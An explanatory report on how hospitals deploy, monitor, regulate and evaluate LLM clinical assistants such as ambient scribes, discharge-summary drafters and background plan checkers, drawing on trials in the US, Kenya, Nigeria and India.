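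A gradual launch limits the damage if training or testing has missed something. Mass General Brigham in Boston monitors how its AI tools perform in practice before it extends them across the health system, according to MedCity News' *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio had to restart a service desk chatbot because the hospital had not put the right processes in place and the opt-out failed (Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*). A similar failure on a ward could be more serious, because a clinician who can't get past a faulty assistant may have to delay treatment.

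### Monitoring after launch

A review of 12 studies of clinical AI found that none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing. Yesil (2026) summarises this result in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* and goes further, describing monitoring after launch as "entirely absent".

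The review's result doesn't show that the 12 hospitals lacked oversight. A study may leave out oversight because its subject is accuracy, because the researchers finished writing before the launch, or because the journal had a word limit. To find out, someone would have to ask the hospitals or inspect their procedures. Some hospitals do monitor their assistants, as Stanford does with ChatEHR. But even if all 12 had good oversight, the gap in reporting matters because other hospitals can't copy a method that nobody has described.

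Hospitals need more than a feedback button to monitor an assistant. At Saint-Luc, clinicians rated fewer than 1% of answers after the hospital-wide launch. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends tracking near misses, adverse events, overrides and differences between groups of patients. A hospital that uses an AI scribe can also review a random sample of its drafts each month.

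A small sample will often miss rare but dangerous errors. If one note in 100 contains a serious medication error, the chance that a random sample of 100 notes contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A monthly sample with no errors therefore doesn't prove that the scribe is safe. The hospital should combine the monthly samples and review notes with new prescriptions more often, because errors in them are more likely to hurt someone.

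The hospital also needs to decide in advance who acts on bad results. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends settling who may authorise, monitor, modify, pause or withdraw a tool. Without that decision, a safety lead who finds three wrong insulin doses in an AI scribe's notes on a Friday may have to wait for Monday's committee meeting while clinicians keep using the scribe.

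### When an approved assistant changes

Suppose a hospital tests a scribe in March and finds that it leaves the examination section blank when nobody mentions an examination. In June, the vendor replaces the LLM with a newer one that writes smoother notes but sometimes fills the blank with "lungs clear". The March test results no longer apply, even though the product's name and screen are the same.

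An assistant's behaviour can change even if the LLM doesn't. A vendor can alter the output just by rewriting the standing instructions, as the NOHARM results showed. A hospital can also change the assistant's behaviour by adding documents to its library or a new source to its data connection.

An assistant can become less accurate while its software stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in coding systems and incoming data among the causes. For example, if a laboratory switches its glucose results from mg/dL to mmol/L, the number for a normal result changes from about 100 to about 5.5. An assistant that ignores the units could report that normal result as dangerously low blood sugar.

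Felix Busch, a physician and researcher in Munich, told Arnett that hospitals should ask vendors whether the hospital can stay on a fixed version of the model, whether the vendor announces updates, and whether the hospital can test or reverse them. A fixed version protects the hospital from unexpected changes, but usually only until the vendor retires it, and it can keep the hospital on a less accurate model. Francisco Rodriguez Campos of ECRI warned in the same article that new versions don't always perform better, so neither always updating immediately nor refusing to update is safe.

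The most practical safeguard is a fixed set of test cases that the hospital runs before and after every important change, as Stanford does for its automations. Because the cases stay the same, new errors are easier to trace to the update than changes in the monthly sample are. The contract has to give the hospital enough notice of changes to run the tests.

If an update fails, the hospital must return to the old version or switch the assistant off. If it is switched off, clinicians need to write notes and search records without it, possibly at an hour's notice. ECRI ranks a sudden loss of access to electronic systems second among its hazards for 2026. A hospital will find such a loss harder to manage if it has reduced its staff or shortened appointments because of an assistant.

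### Which assistants count as medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some clinical decision support. The agency's current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued in January. Two law firms, in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), set out the four conditions that excluded software must meet:

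- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a healthcare professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

An assistant that suggests an antibiotic to a physician and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion could meet all four conditions. It would fail the third if it gave the same advice directly to a patient. The conditions don't fit a scribe well, because a draft note isn't obviously a recommendation, though a drafted order comes closer.

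The FDA's January guidance relaxed one restriction. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)).

The fourth condition covers what the software is intended to let a clinician do, but it doesn't require the vendor to measure how often clinicians review the basis for its advice or catch a mistake. The physicians in the dermatology study could see the LLM's sources and still accepted much of its wrong advice, so a hospital shouldn't treat the exclusion as a sign that clinicians will catch errors.

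FDA clearance does not prove that an AI device benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device the agency had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed unpublished work. The list also covers AI of every kind, so the result is a better guide to the standard of evidence for AI devices than to LLM assistants.

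More specific US rules may follow. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, covering risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. It proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A tool that drafts a discharge letter for review would rank well below one that changes insulin doses by itself. The paper imposes no new duties yet. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

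NHS England issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. As the Auditor General of Ontario describes it, NHS organisations should use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and vendors must meet clinical requirements for accuracy. Class I is the lowest risk class, and manufacturers usually assess these products themselves, so registration doesn't show that anyone outside the company has checked the notes.

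The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is stricter about decision support, generally placing software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, which requires an assessment by an outside body. Software that only stores or transmits records may not be a device. The EU's AI Act treats AI medical devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied its high-risk rules to these devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 August 2028, so hospitals should confirm the date in force before writing it into a contract.

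### Privacy and consent to recording

Boston Children's Hospital kept InternalGPT behind its firewall, required staff to sign in and had a HIPAA agreement with Microsoft, which hosted the models. Microsoft's service did not keep the conversations, but the hospital stored them in an encrypted database. Such logs help a hospital investigate errors, but they also give it more patient data to protect.

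None of these controls applies to an unapproved tool. The Ontario audit describes a hospital where, in September 2024, a former staff member's transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients. It automatically sent notes containing confidential information to current and former staff, without anyone breaking into a system.

The law on consent to recording varies by place. US federal law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, but some states, including California, require everyone's agreement for a confidential conversation. The people who must agree can include a patient's daughter or an interpreter in the room. A hospital that works across several states could ask everyone every time, which takes a few seconds and tells patients that they can refuse.

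Patients need a practical way to refuse the use of AI in their care. One clinician in Ulizio and colleagues' focus groups couldn't think of a way to switch some AI models off and asked whether a patient who objected could still receive care. If a patient objects to an AI scribe, the physician can stop the recording and type instead. Opting out is harder when an assistant automatically summarises every chart.

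The same groups disagreed about how much to tell patients. Patient advocates and ethicists mostly wanted hospitals to inform patients when AI contributes to a diagnosis or treatment plan. Physicians worried that long explanations would overwhelm patients and use up the visit. In Texas, Senate Bill 1188 requires health workers to disclose any use of AI for diagnosis and to review AI-generated records closely.

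### Who is liable for a signed error

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. Suppose an AI scribe records 50 mg of methotrexate instead of 15 mg, the physician signs the note, and the patient is poisoned. A court could order compensation, a licensing board could examine the physician's conduct, the hospital could change its checks, and a regulator could act against the product if it is a medical device. One of these bodies may find fault where another does not.

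A physician who signs a note containing a wrong dose from an AI scribe is in a weak position because she could have checked it. The hospital may share the blame if it knew about similar errors and kept using the scribe, and the vendor may if a defect caused them. The outcome depends on local law, the contract and what each party knew. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that a November 2026 brief from the American Medical Association assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations. The brief is a professional body's position, and courts don't have to follow it.

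Participants in Houston disagreed about who should be responsible when a model contributes to harm. Some thought physicians should carry most of the responsibility, because they make the final decision and may check less carefully if someone else will take the blame. Patients would also know who was responsible for their care. Others thought responsibility should be shared. One clinician argued that if a model breaks six months after launch and the hospital isn't monitoring it, the organisation should be responsible for the harm.

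The second argument is stronger for errors that a careful physician could not have seen. She can check a dose with the patient, but she can't tell that an update has doubled the rate of dose errors across the hospital. Boston Children's clearly tells its staff that the clinician is responsible for every care decision, but that instruction gives clinicians no way to do the hospital's monitoring.

A hospital needs records to find out what happened. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends documenting the system's version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation when the output affects care. In the methotrexate case, the draft would show whether the scribe wrote 50 mg or the physician typed it, and the audio would show whether the patient said 15. If the hospital has deleted both, it may never learn where the mistake came from.

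## Ways of using assistants under clinical responsibility

A clinician can be responsible for a decision she had little chance to influence. Her influence depends largely on whether she or the assistant acts first, and on what information she has when she decides.

| Arrangement | Who acts first | Who decides | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Assistant | The clinician who signs | False statements that she remembers or looks up | Omissions of things she has also forgotten |
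| Background checking | Clinician | The same clinician | Slips that show in her notes, such as a missing test | Anything she didn't notice or write down |
| Gathering and handover | Assistant, with the patient | The clinician who sees the patient | Gaps in a hurried history | A question that neither of them asks |
| Approved replies | Assistant | A clinician, before the patient reads the reply | Bad advice that she recognises | Facts that the patient didn't mention |
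| Fixed automation | Assistant | A trained reviewer | False alarms, and cases nobody had time to look for | Cases that the program doesn't flag |

The same LLM can use the same notes to write a draft for a physician or to check her plan in the background. When she edits a draft, she starts from the assistant's version of events. Background checking should protect her from anchoring on that version because she has already formed her own view, but the assistant can then work only with what she wrote.

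### Drafts of discharge summaries

Stanford researchers tested MedAgentBrief, an assistant that drafts the description of a patient's stay for the discharge summary, on a 24-bed hospital unit. For ten weeks from August 2025, the unit's 11 hospitalists, physicians who care only for inpatients, received a new draft for each patient every morning, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*. Overnight, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a first version, revised it against the notes in date order, checked it for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source. The physicians could use, edit or ignore the draft, and used it for 57% of 384 discharges, as epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports.

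Physicians gave detailed feedback on 100 draft summaries, mostly ones they had used. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They thought that, without editing, 88 would have had no potential for harm, 11 could have caused mild harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. That draft described the patient as having switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that this draft posed no risk, which shows how much these ratings depend on the rater. The ratings also don't show how many errors remained in the summaries that physicians signed.

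Some of the omissions would have occurred even with a better LLM. The system finished each draft overnight, so it missed events on the day of discharge, as well as laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. A hospital could fix much of this by connecting those results to the system and updating the draft when the physician starts the discharge.

Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1.33 is the usual cut-off for significant burnout. But scores rose for two of the ten physicians who answered the survey, and three reported a higher mental load, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Nearly a third of the physicians believed they had saved more than 15 minutes per summary. The record system's logs showed savings for five of the seven physicians with usable data, but the largest saving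 was 2.9 minutes and the change was not statistically significant.

The pilot had no comparison group, so burnout could have fallen for other reasons, such as a quieter season. Drafts could still plausibly reduce burnout without saving time, because correcting a draft can be less tiring than writing from scratch. The researchers warn that hospitals could cancel the benefit by giving physicians more patients.

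### Randomised trials of ambient scribes

The evidence for ambient scribes is stronger. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

| Change compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
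|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Work exhaustion, scale 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Task load, scale 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |

Physicians using DAX Copilot felt less exhausted but did not save a measurable amount of time, much like the hospitalists at Stanford. However, the DAX Copilot physicians knew which group they were in. Burnout was also a secondary outcome, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the result. Physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products.

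Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably diluted the effect. If all the time saved with Nabla came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, they spent about a third less time on those notes. In the multi-site study described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved the most time. Those clinicians may have kept using it because it suited them, so a hospital can't expect the same savings from making everyone use it.

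A second trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which participants start using the scribe at different, randomly chosen times. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day and that work exhaustion also fell. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* seems to describe the same trial, and says the researchers also published their protocols for monitoring and evaluating the scribe. Other hospitals could copy these protocols. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (2026) mentions a third randomised trial, a crossover of two scribes, that also found less burnout and less time spent on notes.

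These results may not carry over to every hospital. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a systematic review, rates the evidence on documentation time as low certainty. Its prediction intervals for burnout, which estimate the range of effects in new settings, include the possibility of no effect.

Hospitals should measure time from logs as well as surveys. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic. According to logs, however, they saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, and that average covers only frequent users. Burnout did not change significantly. Nearly all research on AI scribes comes from outpatient clinics, so it is a weak guide to ward rounds, where several people talk and the note has to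 cover a patient's care over several days.

### Checking a clinician's plan at Penda Health

With AI Consult, the clinician writes first and the model then reviews her notes. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built it for clinical officers, who train for three years plus a supervised year and provide much of Kenya's primary care. When an officer finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o with a summary of local guidelines. The officer then sees a green tick, a yellow bell that she can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge, though she can still keep her plan.

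Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had the tool. The main results cover visits from March onwards:

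| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 |

These figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The reduction is worthwhile, but the raters saw only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, so some of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

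Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

The tool had little effect on treatment until Penda worked on how clinicians used it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by a non-significant 4.3%, and clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, had colleagues coach one another and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the software ran but didn't show its alerts.

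Penda's safety reports included one death in each group. In the group without the tool, a young adult died after seeing an officer for chest pain and a fast pulse. The software had produced several red alerts about the heart and lungs, but they were hidden from the officer. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. Red alerts recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the officer saw them, because the pop-ups were unreliable in the first weeks. Penda's reviewers found no case of the tool's advice causing harm. In three cases it failed to prevent harm, including one where a patient in early pregnancy received an unsuitable drug.

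### Later trials in Kenya and Nigeria

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial, run from April to July 2025 and designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

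Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group.

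Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any effect on treatment failure is probably modest, and that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. Their trial gave officers no extra incentives to follow the advice, which may have reduced the effect but makes the trial more typical of ordinary use.

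An average can hide important individual cases. Njeri, a clinician who used AI Consult, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child who "would have just gone home" without the tool's check. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. This case shows that the tool can help, but a trial also includes patients for whom its advice was useless or wrong.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) raises the most serious doubt about judging care from notes. At two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, and revised it after receiving feedback from an LLM. A physician then examined and treated each patient independently. Later, the physician rated both the original and revised plans. For 491 of the patients, the plans were presented in random order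 to hide which was the revised one.

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the feedback and said they found it helpful. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback also led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but to order more tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. They didn't detect significantly more disease.

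If a health worker doesn't notice that a patient is pale, the note the LLM receives won't mention it, and the LLM may help her write a well-organized plan for the wrong problem. A reviewer who reads the same note won't know the patient was pale either, so the error reductions at Penda may overstate the improvement in care.

An assistant could be more or less useful in hospitals than in these clinics. Only 1.5% of the patients in the Kenyan trial were over 55, and most had common infections that one clinician could treat in a single visit. An inpatient may have years of records, several teams and a dozen drugs, so a background checker would need far more information to be useful. Red alerts in a third of encounters, as at Penda, would overwhelm a busy ward. Hospital physicians also have more training and often a pharmacist to check their orders, which leaves fewer errors for an assistant to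 catch. But each missed error can do more damage, and serious outcomes are more common, so a hospital trial could detect an effect on those outcomes with fewer patients.

### Handing over and approving replies

An assistant that takes a patient's history, as AMIE did in Boston, passes it to a clinician before anyone makes a decision. The clinician can examine the patient and ask the questions again, although she might skip any that the summary seems to answer. Oversight is harder when the assistant replies to patients itself.

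Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore tried this early with CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for people having cataract surgery and their relatives. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) analysed 24 weeks of use by 318 people. The chatbot replied in about nine seconds and labelled the reply as unverified. A doctor or, for practical questions, a coordinator confirmed or corrected it an average of 160 minutes later. Patients might therefore have acted on a wrong answer before it was corrected, for example by drinking coffee before surgery.

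Doctors judged 84.5% of the medical answers accurate and complete, and most corrections added information. The chatbot produced only about 11 answers a day for seven experts to check, but they never checked 25.1% of the practical answers, compared with 1.3% of the medical ones. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that staff had little incentive to answer questions about one patient's circumstances, because such answers couldn't go into the chatbot's library and save work later.

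Which answers are approved also depends on the doctor reviewing them. One doctor confirmed that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another corrected this to two weeks. Both answers went into the library, so the chatbot gave different patients different advice. Inconsistent advice may not matter much for hair washing, but it could for blood thinners before an operation.

If a hospital holds every reply until a clinician approves it, patients avoid unverified advice but may wait hours. A reasonable compromise is to immediately send stored answers that experts have already approved, and hold replies that depend on the patient's own condition for a clinician to review. The assistant should still direct patients with emergency symptoms to urgent care immediately.

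A newer study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), tested g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that takes the history but withholds individual diagnoses and treatment advice until a primary care physician has reviewed the case. The physician can do this after the consultation. In simulated text consultations, the reviewing physicians strongly preferred g-AMIE's work to that of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who followed the same rule.

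The rule may have disadvantaged the human groups, because clinicians normally discuss their thinking with patients as they go. The patients were also simulated. A physician who reviews a finished case can reject a poor diagnosis but can't see signs such as sweating, so she needs an easy way to call the patient before approving anything.

### Fixed automations

When Stanford's ChatEHR screens for infections after surgery, a trained reviewer confirms each flag. The reviewer protects patients from false alarms but never sees the cases the program misses. Suppose 1,000 operations lead to 20 infections, and the program flags 180 patients, 18 of them correctly. Two infections remain among the 820 patients without a flag. If the hospital also reviews a random 100 of those patients, it has a 77% chance of missing both. The hospital would learn more by testing the program on past patients whose infections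 it already knows about.

### Should assistants act on their own?

In the NOHARM study, physicians who had an AI assistant still wrote weaker plans than many AI systems did alone. If the same were true on wards, requiring a physician's approval would make some patients' care worse. Hospitals would then have a reason to let assistants act independently on the tasks they do better than physicians.

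The Kenyan trial gives this argument some support. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

However, those experts were reading notes, so they may have missed good reasons for ignoring an alert. An officer might have known that the patient couldn't afford a test or had already refused it. In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the useful ones. Following every recommendation wouldn't have helped, because the recommendations were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices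 as towards them. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap, so missing information was only part of the problem.

Another objection to letting an assistant act alone is accountability. A physician can explain her decision to the patient, and a licensing board can stop her from practising. With an assistant, the hospital has to decide in advance who answers for the result. It could name a clinician for each automated task, much as a laboratory director answers for results that machines release. That might be more honest than having a physician sign hundreds of outputs she has no time to check, but the named clinician would need the authority to switch the task off.

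The lack of outcome data is a harder objection to answer. NOHARM scores written plans, and in Kenya better plans did not lead to a significant fall in treatment failure. None of these trials let an LLM treat patients without a clinician, so they can't show how often an LLM working alone would cause serious harm. It could also repeat the same mistake with every similar patient before anyone noticed.

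The case for letting an assistant treat hospital patients alone is therefore weak for now, but there is a much stronger case for letting it call for help. If an infant's oxygen is low and the clinician hasn't responded to a red alert, the assistant could page a second clinician without asking permission. The worst likely result is an unnecessary call, as long as such calls stay rare enough for staff to answer them. The assistant should not be able to cancel a review or close an alert on its own.

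### A staged rollout

Penda's experience shows why a hospital should introduce an assistant in stages. Its staff first audited 100 randomly chosen outputs from an early version and found none unsafe. But a sample that small can't rule out an unsafe rate of about 3%. The audit also couldn't show that the later version would slow down when many clinicians used it at once, which Penda discovered only by watching clinicians at work.

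The table applies the same approach to an assistant that checks medication orders in the background. The numbers are examples, and a hospital should set its own before each stage begins, because it is tempting to lower a threshold after missing it.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for advancing | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent testing | The assistant runs on current orders, and only reviewers see its alerts | No dangerous advice in 300 reviewed alerts, and it catches 80% of errors planted in test orders | Any dangerous advice, until the hospital fixes the cause and repeats the test |
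| Supervised pilot | Ten clinicians on one ward see the alerts, and a pharmacist reviews each one the same day | Clinicians act on 60% of the correct alerts and reject 90% of the wrong ones | A wrong alert changes a patient's treatment before the pharmacist catches it |
| Limited use | A random half of clinicians on several wards have the assistant | Signed orders contain significantly fewer serious errors than those of the other half | More serious errors than the other half, or more than two extra minutes per patient |
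| Wider use | All wards have it, with monthly samples and tests after each update | Serious errors stay within 20% of the rate in limited use | The rate doubles or an update fails the fixed tests |

If a sample of 300 contains no dangerous advice, the true rate is probably below 1%. That may still be too high for an assistant that produces hundreds of alerts a day, so the pharmacist's review in the pilot matters. The planted errors matter too, because an assistant could avoid giving dangerous advice by almost never raising an alert.

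Silent testing raises an ethical problem, as the death of the young adult with chest pain shows. A hospital that records a warning about a patient in danger and shows it to nobody may miss a chance to help. Reviewers should therefore read the most severe alerts within minutes and phone the ward if an alert looks correct. The test is then not completely silent, but reviewers can still record what the clinician did before the call.

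Random assignment during limited use is worth the trouble because, without it, a hospital might credit the assistant with an improvement that came from a new pharmacist or a milder winter. One hospital is unlikely to have enough patients to measure an effect on deaths, so it has to measure serious errors instead. Reviewers should check some of these errors at the bedside as well as in the notes. Several hospitals that use the same product could pool their results to look for effects on patients.

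Drafting tools need different measures. For discharge summaries, a hospital could count the important omissions that remain after the physician signs, and stop using the assistant if there are more than in summaries written without it. A fall in burnout would be a good reason to keep using the assistant if the error rate stayed the same, but it shouldn't justify a higher error rate.
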